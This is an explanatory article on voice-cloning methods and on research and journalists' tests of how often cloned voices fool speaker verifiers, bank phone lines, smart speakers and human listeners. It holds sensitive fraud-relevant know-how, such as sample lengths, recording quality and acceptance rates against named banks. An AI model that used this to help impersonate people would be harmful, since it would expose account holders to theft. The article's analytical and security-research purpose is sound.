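At $t=0$ there is only noise, and at $t=1$ only speech. If one entry is 4 in the noise and 10 in the spectrogram, it stands at 5.5 a quarter of the way along, and its velocity is 6 from beginning to end. Training shows the network partly noisy spectrograms and penalises errors in its estimate $v$ of the velocity:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\left\|v(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\right\|^2$$

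Here $c$ is the text and audio given to the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over recordings, noise and values of $t$. When the system generates new speech, it has no target $x_1$, so it starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps in the direction the network estimates.

The best-known early example for speech is Meta's *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), a model trained to fill hidden stretches of recordings using the surrounding audio and the full transcript. To clone a voice, the model receives the target's sample followed by a blank to fill. A separate network sets how long each sound in "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" should last. If the total is two seconds, the blank consists of 200 slices of 80 random numbers each. The flow turns these numbers into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

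Voicebox used no speaker labels or ready-made speaker embeddings. Speech recognition software mistranscribed 1.9% of its words, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, and Voicebox ran up to 20 times as fast as VALL-E. It needed 16 steps to generate speech, compared with 150 for NaturalSpeech 2, a diffusion model from the same year.

Developers have since combined these approaches. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes language models that predict codes as the mainstream in production, because they can reuse much of the technology built for text. However, any detail that the codec cannot express is lost. To avoid this limit, dots.tts represents speech as lists of continuous numbers instead of codes. A language model determines what should come next, and a flow-matching network generates the numbers for about a sixth of a second of speech at a time.

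### Changing the speaker and keeping the words

Voice conversion needs no text. Somebody says "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" in their own voice, and the system reproduces it in the target's. CycleGAN and its relatives could do this only between voices they had trained on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, were among the first to convert speech to the voice of someone the model had never heard, and they managed it without adversarial training:

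$$C_1=E_c(X_1),\qquad S_2=E_s(X_2),\qquad \hat{X}_{1\to2}=D(C_1,S_2)$$

The content encoder $E_c$ takes the spoken sentence $X_1$ and should keep only the words and their delivery. The speaker encoder $E_s$ computes an embedding from a recording of the target speaker, $X_2$. The decoder $D$ combines the two encoders' outputs into a new spectrogram.

The model is trained to reconstruct recordings, without converting any voices. A content encoder compresses each recording, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed content and the same speaker's embedding. For every 32 slices of spectrogram, or 2,560 numbers, the encoder can pass on only 64. Because the decoder already gets the speaker's characteristics from the embedding, reconstruction works best when the encoder uses those 64 numbers for everything else. If this bottleneck is too wide, traces of the original speaker leak through, and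 if it is too narrow, words go missing. At the right width, the content contains nothing about who spoke, so the decoder works just as well with another person's embedding.

Later systems use more information about the target voice than a single embedding. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts speech within a codec's internal representation. It uses both an embedding, which keeps the speaker's identity consistent throughout the utterance, and a spectrogram of the target's speech, which shows how the voice changes from moment to moment. To train the system, the researchers used an older converter to generate parallel recordings (the same words in different voices), which were once laborious to collect.

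Because voice conversion starts from a real person's speech, it keeps that person's timing and emphasis, but it also keeps their accent instead of the target's. According to Sun and colleagues, conversion models typically transfer the target voice's tone and average intonation but do not reliably capture the target's pronunciation.

### What generators share with verifiers

Jia and colleagues took their speaker encoder directly from speaker verification. It was trained to give recordings of the same person high cosine similarity and recordings of different people low similarity, which is the comparison a verifier makes. Qian and colleagues used the same kind of encoder. Both generators therefore worked from a voiceprint much like the one a bank stores, and they received mainly the traits that help a verifier tell people apart.

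This is a good reason to expect clones to score well, but not a guarantee. Jia and colleagues never compared the embedding of the finished speech with the target's during training, and a bank's verifier would be a different network. To allow for that difference, the researchers tested the clones with a separate verifier trained on speech from 113,000 people. Its equal error rate was 5.08% when the test speech was cloned and 0.93% when it was real. The impostor trials in this test scored a clone of one person against somebody else's voiceprint, so the low 5.08% figure means that clones usually resembled the right person more than the others, not that attacks would succeed at that rate.

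In a further test, the researchers enrolled cloned versions of ten people as if they were ten additional speakers. The verifier could mostly tell each person from their clone, with an equal error rate of 2.86%. Clones scored above 0.6 against the real person but above 0.7 against other clones of that person. A bank could not make this comparison because it holds only the customer's own voiceprint, not a cloned one.

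The borrowed encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because VALL-E and Voicebox have none. Both papers measured the similarity between the output and the sample on the same kind of test:

| Speech | Speaker encoder | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Yes | 0.337 |
| VALL-E | No | 0.580 |
| Voicebox | No | 0.681 |
| Two real recordings of one person | – | 0.754 |

VALL-E and Voicebox were also trained on far more speech than YourTTS, so the table shows only that a system can do well without an encoder, not that encoders do harm. A broader explanation that fits all four designs is that a verifier measures properties of sound, and a model must reproduce those properties to continue someone's speech convincingly, whichever network measures them.

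A person's absence from the training data offers little protection against voice cloning. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* that current models place a new voice in a general space of voices learned from many speakers, rather than retrieving it from stored examples, so deleting one person's recordings leaves that space largely intact.

Some newer systems again have a direct link to speaker verification. The flow-matching part of dots.tts receives an embedding from CAM++, an encoder that *FlexiVoice* (2026) uses as a speaker-verification model. Several developers also use such models to score a generator's output during training. The systems in *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), *SwanVoice* (2026), *AuK Technical Report* (2026) and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) are all rewarded for speech that is close to the sample in a speaker-embedding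 space, as well as for getting the words right. This training pushes the output towards a high score on much the same measure that a verifier applies, although its aim is a more faithful voice and none of the four systems was designed to defeat a voice check. The overlap makes the shared-representation argument stronger for these systems than it was in 2018.

Using a speaker-verification model as a training reward makes a system's published similarity scores harder to interpret. TTS-1 takes its reward from a verification model in the WavLM family, and VALL-E was scored with a model from the same family. A system trained with one verifier may score better on it than on an unfamiliar one. *FlexiVoice* found that embeddings respond to pitch and emotion as well as to the voice, so a flat delivery can score higher than an expressive one.

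Scores from different verifiers are not comparable. In one of Lertpetchpun and colleagues' tests, cloned speech averaged 0.90 against the sample it imitated and 0.91 against the mean embedding of the most similar other person in a group of 15. A score of 0.90 on that verifier is therefore very weak evidence that a clone matches its target, whereas on the verifier in the table, even real recordings of the same person reached only 0.754.

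### From hours of speech to seconds

WaveNet's English voice required a full day of recordings from one person. According to Jia and colleagues, VoiceLoop, a model that could learn new voices, needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech to give good results. Adobe's VoCo required about the same amount, while Lyrebird required far less, at one minute. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of openly released models from the Qwen team, reports cloning a voice from three seconds of speech.

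| System | Year | Speech from the target | Speech from other people used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, English voice | 2016 | 24.6 hours | None |
| Jia and colleagues | 2018 | About 5 seconds | 436 hours, plus 36 million short clips for the encoder |
| VALL-E | 2023 | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | 3 seconds | Over 5 million hours |

Voice-cloning systems such as Lyrebird learn what voices have in common from other people's speech, and need a sample of the target's speech only to identify which voice to produce. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes speaker adaptation from zero-shot cloning. Adaptation retrains a model on the target's speech, which takes time and a fair amount of audio. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model unchanged and uses the sample only when generating speech.

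A longer speech sample improves the clone up to a point that depends on the system's design. In Jia and colleagues' tests, listeners' similarity ratings rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three, then fell slightly to 3.18 with ten. Their system reduces the sample to 256 numbers, which limits how much detail about the voice it can keep. VALL-E uses the sample itself, and its similarity score from an automatic speaker verifier kept rising, from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten on a set of 108 speakers. Some of that gain comes from the verifier, which also scored real recordings higher when it had more speech to compare.

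Voice cloning probably became a practical threat to authentication around 2018, when it began to require only a few seconds of a person's recorded speech, such as a voicemail greeting, and no transcript.

### Speaking without delay

Current systems start speaking before a listener would notice a delay. *An Ultra-Low Latency, End-to-End Streaming Speech Synthesis Architecture* (2026) gives 200 milliseconds as the widely accepted limit for an imperceptible delay in conversation. Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds, and dots.tts after 85, or 54 when it receives the text piece by piece.

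Much of the time saved comes from starting to speak before the full sentence has arrived. *VoXtream2* (2026) calls this full-stream synthesis: the system takes in text and sends out sound in small pieces. It could be saying "The parcel" before the word "Tuesday" has arrived. After that, it only has to generate speech at least as fast as it plays. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) reports 9.6 milliseconds of computing for each 80 milliseconds of speech, compared with 20.3 for Qwen3-TTS on the same graphics card.

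These are laboratory times for a single user. With six people sharing the system, the fastest Qwen3-TTS model took 299 milliseconds to start. The figures also exclude telephone network delays and the time a person or another program needs to produce a reply.

Generating speech faster makes it sound less like the target speaker. According to *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity in Few-Step Token-Conditioned Flow-Matching TTS* (2026), production systems often cut flow matching to two to four runs of the network, and speaker similarity drops in that range. Real-time conversion involves a similar compromise. X-VC processes speech in short overlapping chunks, and Zheng and colleagues say that under those conditions it remains difficult to keep the target's voice, the words and a natural sound all at once.

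Cloned speech no longer has to be prepared in advance. In a text-independent check, the unpredictable conversation makes it hard to use old recordings, but it doesn't hinder a system that can generate any new sentence within a fraction of a second.

### Where clones go wrong

Accent has been a weakness from the start. Jia and colleagues' encoder was trained only on North American English, and their system sometimes gave British speakers a different accent. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of speech but still did worse on a collection with varied accents than on audiobooks. Sun and colleagues add that a model may pronounce common words consistently but switch to another accent on a rare one.

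Cloned voices tend to lose what is peculiar to one person, partly because training that minimises average error favours speech typical of people in general. Habits such as a creaky voice or a drawn-out final syllable depend on context, and few systems model them explicitly.

Small errors can also accumulate in long passages, because each new stretch of speech builds on the last. The dots.tts report explains that a codec with a fixed list of codes partly corrects these errors by replacing a slightly wrong sound with a valid one. dots.tts uses continuous numbers, which lack this safeguard, so the report describes a redesign to limit the drift. Qwen3-TTS can now speak fluently for more than ten minutes. A verifier that needs only a few seconds of speech would seldom encounter the problem.

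The most thorough recent study of fidelity is *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, by Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026). They recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States and cloned their voices with two open-source programs and one commercial service. They gave each system a recording of one sentence from a standard passage and had it generate the next, so it could not simply copy the recording. 177 listeners then rated real and cloned clips in random order without knowing which was which.

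The clones sounded warmer, more authoritative, more like customer service and, surprisingly, more human than the people they were based on. The average warmth rating rose from 2.4 to 2.8 out of 5, and the clones sounded much more like native speakers. The change appeared with all three systems and persisted when they were given about 37 seconds of speech instead of a single sentence. Unlike image style transfer, where someone chooses the style, these systems imposed a style that nobody had requested.

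The voices also became more alike. Zhou and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to recognise 43 of the speakers from basic acoustic measurements. The better one identified the right speaker for 85% of real clips, while one trained and tested on clones did so for 53%. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so the clones kept a good deal of each speaker's identity but lost much of what set the speakers apart. The researchers also used one of the programs to clone each voice, then clone the result, and so on for 50 rounds. The voices rose in pitch, moved steadily away from the originals and drew closer together. Nobody would do this in practice, but the common direction shows that the errors were not random, because random errors would have scattered the voices.

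The speakers were all non-native, so the systems had more accent to remove, and the shift may well be smaller for people who already sound like most of the training data. These results also don't show that voice checks are safe. Zhou and colleagues found that, at their default settings, the systems already produced speech very similar to the source in embedding space. A clone can lose a customer's accent, a change a relative would notice at once, and still be close to the customer by the measure a verifier uses.

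## How often cloned speech passes automatic voice checks

Published success rates for cloned speech against automatic voice checks range from under 4% to 100%. Verifiers, cloning programs and recordings differ between studies, and some services allow more tries than others, so a rate means little unless it is clear what the researchers counted.

Early studies tested software that few services would use now. Wang and colleagues list tests from 2010 onwards of synthetic or converted speech against statistical verifiers that predate neural speaker embeddings. In 2015 Mukhopadhyay, Shirvanian and Saxena tested a voice conversion program of that generation on an open-source verifier and on human listeners, apparently the first study to do both. In their 2018 Black Hat demonstration, John Seymour and Azeem Aqil reported that speech from freely available text-to-speech models fooled standard voice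 authentication systems. In 2021 Wenger and colleagues tested two systems, AUTOVC and the one by Jia and colleagues, on real products, including Amazon's Alexa and the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

These studies made the threat credible. But most needed minutes to an hour of the target's speech, or targets whose voices were already in the training data, and they covered only tens of people. They left open what a non-expert could do with one short recording of a stranger.

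### Five cloning programs and eight voice checks

*From One Stolen Utterance*, which Wang and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, studied that question on a much larger scale. The researchers, based at Zhejiang University, assumed an attacker who has a single recording of at most 15 seconds and uses ready-made cloning programs without retraining them or editing their output. They used four open-source programs and one commercial one, of which three generated speech from text and two converted an existing recording. One of the five was an unofficial version of a model that Microsoft had described but not released.

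Three of the eight voice checks were open-source verifiers that compare embeddings by cosine similarity. A fourth was a verification service that the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK sells to developers. The others were WeChat's voice login, the mobile app of an unnamed national bank, and two smart speakers, Amazon's Echo and Alibaba's TmallGenie.

The paper's figure of more than 7,000 speakers applies only to its tests of open-source verifiers. Those tests targeted 7,182 people from public speech collections, most of them audiobook readers or volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice project. iFLYTEK charges for its service, so the researchers tested it with clones of only 469 people. The apps and smart speakers need particular phrases that the public collections lack, so for those tests the researchers recorded 18 volunteers, all Chinese students in their twenties and thirties.

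The test was also harder for the volunteers' clones in one respect. The researchers played them aloud to the phone or smart speaker (a presentation attack), and sound loses some detail as it passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

### Counting clones and counting people

Wang and colleagues report two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) counts clones, and what they call the victim compromise rate (VCR) counts people:

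$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{clones accepted}}{\text{clones tried}}\qquad\text{VCR}_n=\frac{\text{people with a clone accepted within }n\text{ tries}}{\text{people targeted}}$$

The same attack success rate can leave different numbers of people exposed. Suppose researchers make three voice clones of each of ten people and a check accepts 12 of the 30, an attack success rate of 40%. Those 12 could be all three clones of four people or be spread across eight people, so the check could have accepted at least one clone for 40% of the people or for 80%.

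The ranges below run from the least to the most successful cloning program on each check.

| Voice check | People | Clones accepted | People impersonated | Tries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open-source verifiers | 7,182 | 4–97% | 13–99% | 10 |
| iFLYTEK service | 469 | 27–81% | 42–99% | 10 |
| WeChat | 18 | 24–30% | 57–81% | 10 |
| Bank app | 18 | 31–45% | 67–69% | 3 |
| Two smart speakers | 18 | 39–100% | Not reported | – |

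The paper's best-known figures are the highest in these ranges. "Above 96%" is the highest of 15 results, one for each pairing of a cloning program with an open-source verifier, and the lowest is 3.91%. Given ten tries, the best program for each of the three verifiers also impersonated more than 96% of people. The 81% for closed systems is the highest of five results on iFLYTEK's service alone. The plain average over the five programs is roughly 60% on each of the three open-source verifiers and on iFLYTEK.

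A service deciding whether to trust voices should plan for the higher numbers, because a thief can choose a better program. But 96% is too high for cloning programs in general, since two of the five stayed below 50% on all four systems.

### The bank app

The bank's app accepts a voiceprint for transfers and cash withdrawals. A customer enrols by reading out five random eight-digit sequences, then reads out a new one at each later check. Random digits, like free conversation, prevent an attacker from using old recordings but not from using a speech generator.

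The researchers used each of two programs to make 108 clones, three from each of two speech samples from each of the 18 volunteers. The app accepted 49 of the first program's clones (45.37%) and 34 of the second's (31.48%). Within three tries, the first program got past the check for 69.45% of the volunteers and the second for 66.67%.

The paper's introduction mixes up these measures. It reports 45.37% for the bank and 80.56% for WeChat as victim compromise rates, but the results section shows that 45.37% is the share of clones that the bank app accepted. The bank's victim compromise rate is 69.45%, which is still not quite comparable with WeChat's because it allows only three tries instead of ten.

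The 69% rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 18 people, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 86%. That interval allows only for chance, and the rate might differ for customers who are older than the students tested or have other accents.

Some people's clones seem to have failed repeatedly. If each clone had independently had a 45% chance of passing, at least one of three tries would have succeeded for about 84% of the volunteers, well above the 69% observed. The pattern is clearer on WeChat, which accepted 30.00% of one program's clones and 24.17% of the other's. Within ten tries, the first program succeeded for only 57.36% of people, while the second succeeded for 80.56%. A service that knows only what share of clones pass therefore cannot work out how many of its customers are exposed.

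The number of attempts allowed also matters. WeChat allowed more than ten failed logins before it blocked access, while the bank allowed fewer. A given clone was more likely to pass the bank's check than WeChat's, which is surprising because the bank's check protects money. The bank's stricter limit on failed attempts partly compensated for this weakness.

Wang and colleagues used cloned speech to complete a transfer and a withdrawal from a cash machine, but they did not try to overcome the bank's other authentication factors. The 69.45% is the share of volunteers whose cloned speech passed the voice check, and a thief could presumably have taken money from fewer of them. The enrolment was also a little artificial, because the researchers assembled the digit sequences from recordings of single digits instead of asking the volunteers to read each sequence aloud.

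### Smart speakers

The researchers tested whether cloned speech could get smart speakers to do three things: recognise the speaker as the owner, reveal private information, and buy something. TmallGenie accepted every clone from one program on all three tasks and at least 94% of those from the other. On the Echo, one program's clones succeeded every time on the first two tasks and 83.33% of the time on the purchase, while the other's succeeded between 38.89% and 77.78% of the time.

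All of these percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so a different outcome for one volunteer changes a result by more than five percentage points. The paper's list of contributions includes a figure of "over 93%" for smart speakers that does not appear in the detailed results. Elsewhere, the introduction makes a general claim of 100%, which holds for only some combinations of program and task.

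### What would a stranger have scored?

Wang and colleagues do not report the acceptance threshold of any of the eight checks, or how often each one accepts strangers and refuses genuine users. This is the study's largest gap, because a smart speaker that accepts every clone may have a good verifier that clones can fool, or it may accept almost anyone. A simple way to tell is to have another person make the same request in their own voice.

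The gap matters less for open-source verifiers such as the one based on ECAPA-TDNN, because other researchers have measured their accuracy with ordinary impostors. But the result still depends on the threshold, and a bank would probably choose a stricter one than a research toolkit uses.

The quality of the target's recording strongly affected whether clones passed. In a separate experiment with the 2,418 audiobook readers, the researchers changed one property of the recording at a time. About 85% of clones passed when the recording was clean, and under 4% when it contained noise as loud as the speech. Length mattered less, and 65% of clones still passed when made from five seconds of clean speech. The volunteers' recordings were also relatively clean. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that speech taken from a phone call or social media would often be noisier and more compressed, which could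 lower the success rate.

Accents affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. On the ECAPA-TDNN verifier, one program's clones of 31 speakers of Nigerian English passed 59% of the time, compared with 92% for 120 speakers from Britain and Ireland. That gap fits the generators' known weakness with less common accents. On iFLYTEK's service, however, 95% of the same program's Nigerian clones passed, compared with only 70% of its British and Irish clones. The verifier evidently matters as much as the generator in determining which customers are most exposed.

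In tests with fewer than 100 people, Wenger and colleagues found that clones of women's voices were more than 20% more likely to succeed than clones of men's. Wang and colleagues tested 7,047 speakers and found no statistically significant difference, although they mention a gap of 3.2% in their introduction. Age had a small effect. People in their seventies were the hardest to impersonate, and clones of their voices succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often than clones of teenagers' voices. Both effects are tiny compared with the differences between cloning programs.

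### The same clones, heard by people and detectors

The researchers also played clones to 30 students and staff aged 18 to 30. Each listener heard 100 pairs of recordings, one real and one cloned, labelled each recording as genuine or synthetic, and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Depending on the program, listeners judged 35% to 68% of the clones to be genuine and matched 43% to 67% to the right person. They recognised only 69% of the real recordings as real, so they accepted clones from the most convincing program about as often as real speech.

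The 68% for listeners and the 96% for verifiers measure different failures. Listeners were fooled if they judged that a recording came from any human being, whereas verifiers had to accept it as a particular customer. The listeners also knew that some of the recordings were fake, which someone answering the telephone normally does not, but this did not help them much. Disliking voice cloning may have helped. The 20 listeners who disliked it took 53% of clones for genuine, compared with 64% for the other ten, though these groups are too small to confirm an effect.

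Wang and colleagues ran two well-known synthetic-speech detectors on the clones without retraining them, and both did poorly. The detectors' equal error rates rose from 1.13% and 2.85% on the standard test collections to 46.14% and 16.24% on the clones; guessing would give 50%. A third tool looks for a watermark, an inaudible mark that a generator adds to its output. It found essentially every clone that carried the tool's own watermark, but it was useless for clones with no watermark or a different one.

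The open-source verifiers were all tested without a detector, which might have stopped some of the clones. It is unknown whether the bank's app had one, because Wang and colleagues tested the app from outside and had no information about how it worked.

Before publication, the researchers informed Amazon, Alibaba, WeChat and the bank. Amazon, Alibaba and the bank acknowledged the vulnerability. The bank met with the researchers several times and then asked them to delay publication by six months, and Alibaba worked with them on countermeasures. The paper records no acknowledgement from WeChat.

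### A threshold meant to stop all but one stranger in 10,000

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state a false acceptance rate, which the larger study does not. They chose 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech and trained three open-source cloning programs on 20 minutes of each person's voice. Each program then generated another 20 minutes of speech per person.

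The verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN network. The researchers set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, or one stranger in 10,000, which is the rate NIST requires for the biometrics it permits. At that setting, it accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three programs.

Dividing these figures by the nominal rate gives

$$\frac{43.1\%}{0.01\%}=4{,}310\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{82.7\%}{0.01\%}=8{,}270,$$

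so the verifier accepted clones roughly 4,300 to 8,300 times as often as it should accept strangers. This does not mean that cloning makes a customer's account thousands of times less safe. The 0.01% covers only zero-effort impostors, so it reflects how distinct people's voices are. The 43.1% and 82.7% cover deliberate imitations, so they reflect how good the imitations are. A customer's risk also depends on how often anybody tries a clone, which neither kind of rate measures.

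The acceptance rates are more useful than their ratio, which can grow even while a verifier improves. Suppose a stricter threshold cut false acceptances to 0.001% and the share of clones accepted from 43.1% to 30%. The check would be safer against both kinds of impostor, yet the ratio would rise from 4,310 to 30,000.

A stricter threshold would also refuse more genuine customers. The clones' average similarity to their targets was 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68 for the three programs. Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two real recordings of one person, so the best program's average was within the range for genuine customers. The paper does not report how many genuine attempts the chosen threshold refused.

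The 0.01% false acceptance rate is also uncertain, because the researchers set the threshold on development data and do not report the rate on other recordings. If the development data came from the ten speakers they had set aside for that purpose, it contained only 45 different pairs of people, which is weak evidence for a rate of one in 10,000 however many clips each person contributed.

Two claims in the paper's abstract go further than the experiment. The first is that clones can easily get past "commercial speaker verification systems". According to the method section, the researchers tested a verifier they had trained themselves on VoxCeleb, not a company's product. The second is that cloning needs only "very small samples". The experiment used twenty minutes of speech, which is little compared with the day that WaveNet needed but 80 times as much as Wang and colleagues allowed. Many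 bank customers don't have that much speech online, though podcasters and politicians do.

Hong and colleagues had much more speech to learn from, but they did not get higher rates than Wang and colleagues, whose programs ranged from 11% to 91% on the same type of network. The strict threshold may be the reason. The languages, cloning programs and recordings also differed, so the two experiments do not show how much each factor contributed. Both show that a verifier that separates strangers well can accept a large share of clones. Hong and colleagues also tested synthetic-speech detectors, which often failed on unfamiliar generators.

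Both studies used cloning programs that newer ones have since surpassed. Sun and colleagues say that current zero-shot models produce speech nearly as similar to the target's voice as real speech is. Better clones should score higher against an unchanged verifier. But suppliers have had time to change their verifiers, so the 2025 rates could now be too low for some services and too high for others.

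### Reporters and their own accounts

Neither research team telephoned a bank. Several journalists did, each with a clone of their own voice and, in most cases, their own account.

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, tested a clone of his voice on the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank in the UK. He described the test in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice*. He had made the clone from about five minutes of speech with a free online service. The line asked for his date of birth and then for the phrase "my voice is my password". The system rejected the clone several times before accepting a revised version. Cox could then see the balance and a list of recent payments. He does not report trying to move any money.

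Lloyds had told customers that its system analysed over 100 characteristics of the voice, and that a voice was unique "like your fingerprint". After the test, the bank said the voice check was optional, was one of several layers of security, and was more secure than traditional security questions. The voice check may well be more secure, since those questions are weak.

A Guardian Australia reporter repeated the experiment in March 2023 on his own Centrelink account. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that four minutes of speech were enough, even though Services Australia said on its website that the system included liveness detection, a check that the voice comes from a live person. Centrelink callers also have to enter a customer number, which the reporter knew. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*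 notes that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) used voice verification from the same supplier, Nuance. The ATO also asks for a tax file number before it invites a caller to enrol. The reporter got into a Centrelink account, so his test is only indirect evidence about the ATO.

The following month, Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern reported that a clone of her voice had got past her bank's telephone login and deceived her family. IAPP's *AI voice and video tool creates convincing replicas* and OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023) summarise her column. Neither mentions what else the bank asked for, so it is hard to judge how much protection the voice check provided.

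The best-described later test is by the BBC reporter Shari Vahl. An expert cloned her voice from a radio interview, which is closer to a real theft than using a recording made for the purpose. Vahl reported in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that both Santander and Halifax accepted the clone. Halifax belongs to the same banking group as Lloyds, so the results for those two banks may not be independent. Vahl first played the clone through studio loudspeakers and later got the same result at home with a tablet.

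In that test the phone was a second safeguard, because Santander's line announced that it recognised Vahl's registered number before it asked for her voice. A thief would therefore have needed her unlocked phone as well, which Vahl thought difficult but quite possible after a street theft. Santander replied that voice was "one element" of its security, and that its other checks depended on what the customer asked for. The information she reached could still help a criminal, because someone who can recite a customer's recent payments can pose convincingly as the bank.

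A Business Insider reporter named Hoover got less far. According to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*, she used her synthetic voice to get her account balance but failed to change her card's PIN or her email address. She could not tell whether the bank had noticed the synthetic voice. The article does not indicate that the bank compared it with a voiceprint, so she may have tested the bank's other procedures rather than speaker verification.

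These tests prove that particular services accepted particular clones over real telephone lines, conditions the research papers did not cover. They cannot be used to estimate how often clones pass. A check that stopped 39 clones out of 40 would still let one through if enough reporters tried, and a reporter whose clone fails has less of a story to publish. The Lloyds system did not accept everything, as it repeatedly refused Cox's attempts. The reporters also knew their own dates of birth and customer numbers and could call from their own phones, so they did not face the first obstacles a stranger would.

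A successful attack with a cloned voice does not prove that cloning was necessary. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled his voice, and his non-identical twin Joe then got into the account by imitating him over the telephone. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* reported that HSBC promised to review ways of making the check more sensitive. A brother's voice is already much like the customer's, and cloning gives a similar advantage to people who sound nothing like the customer.

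## Human listeners and the record of fraud

Many voice checks involve no software. An employee, a colleague or a relative answers the phone, recognises the caller's voice and does what the caller asks. The largest reported thefts using cloned voices have relied on people making such checks.

A listener can mistake a clone for a particular person's voice and can also mistake it for real speech. Automatic systems split these judgements between a speaker verifier and a synthetic-speech detector. People often judge only whose voice it is. Someone who hears a brother's voice on the telephone probably never considers whether a machine produced it.

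### Same person, or real recording?

Wang and colleagues asked their 30 listeners both questions about the same clips. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put each question to a separate, much larger group. They used recordings of 220 native English speakers in the United States and cloned each voice from two of the speaker's recordings with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Each clone then spoke the words of the speaker's other recordings. The clips averaged about five seconds.

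The first group, of 304 listeners, heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When the clips came from different people, the researchers chose voices with similar speaker embeddings so that the task would not be too easy.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers (median listener) |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
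| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two similar-sounding people | 11.1% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 3.6% |

The typical listener had a false acceptance rate of about 11% and accepted 83% of clones. A good verifier accepts far fewer strangers but can be just as vulnerable to clones. The listeners did sometimes notice a difference, since 59% of them accepted every genuine pair but only 27% accepted every clone.

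The second group, of 300, heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two examples of each. They identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real recordings, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but with older generators.

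Listeners also mistook about a third of the real recordings for artificial ones. Suppose one call in a thousand used a clone. A person who hung up whenever a voice seemed artificial would cut off about 326 genuine callers in those thousand calls, and would still have only a 61% chance of catching the clone.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked only the second question and got a worse result. They ran three experiments, each with 50 listeners in the UK. In one, listeners heard 40 real voices and ElevenLabs clones of the same 40 people, and called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. The researchers summarised performance with a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart:

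$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real voices that a listener called human, $F$ is the share of clones they called human, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A listener who cannot hear any difference scores 0, however often they answer "human". For 62% and 58%, the positions are 0.31 and 0.20, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.1. Lavan and colleagues reported an average of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The same formula gives about 0.7 for the averages from Barrington and colleagues.

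The way the clips were prepared may explain much of the gap. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, regenerated any clip with an obvious fault, and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned recordings. This took away some cues listeners might have used. A fraudster can also discard bad attempts when preparing a message in advance, but not when improvising during a live call.

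In the same experiments, listeners' judgements of real voices varied with the artificial voices they heard alongside them. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the artificial voices were generic ones that copied nobody, but other listeners called only 62% of those same recordings human when the artificial voices were clones. In a third experiment that mixed all three kinds, listeners called 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices human. People who have heard convincing fakes evidently begin to doubt real voices, which is a drawback of any campaign that warns the public about cloning.

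### Can people learn to listen better?

Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing the caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for clips in which the speaker read a script, 76.7% for unscripted answers and 83.3% for clips that contained both. The unscripted clips still tended to be longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the length or the lack of a script helped, and neither effect was statistically significant when they analysed the two together.

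The advice may also work less well against a live caller than the follow-up implies. The study's clones were made with text-to-speech, which had to reproduce other people's spontaneous answers from a transcript. A fraudster using voice conversion would speak spontaneously, and the software would keep the timing and hesitations. In the first group, who judged identity, longer clips led to more "same person" answers. A long call might therefore make a listener both more suspicious of the sound and surer of who is speaking.

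Listeners were often mistaken about which cues helped. They mentioned background noise 79 times, but the researchers found that it had no significant effect on performance. The listeners who were worst at spotting clones relied on breathing as much as on inflection. All the listeners classified six clips correctly. These were all real recordings with mouth clicks, and several also had an "um" or "ah". Such sounds helped confirm that a voice was real, but a clip without them was not necessarily cloned.

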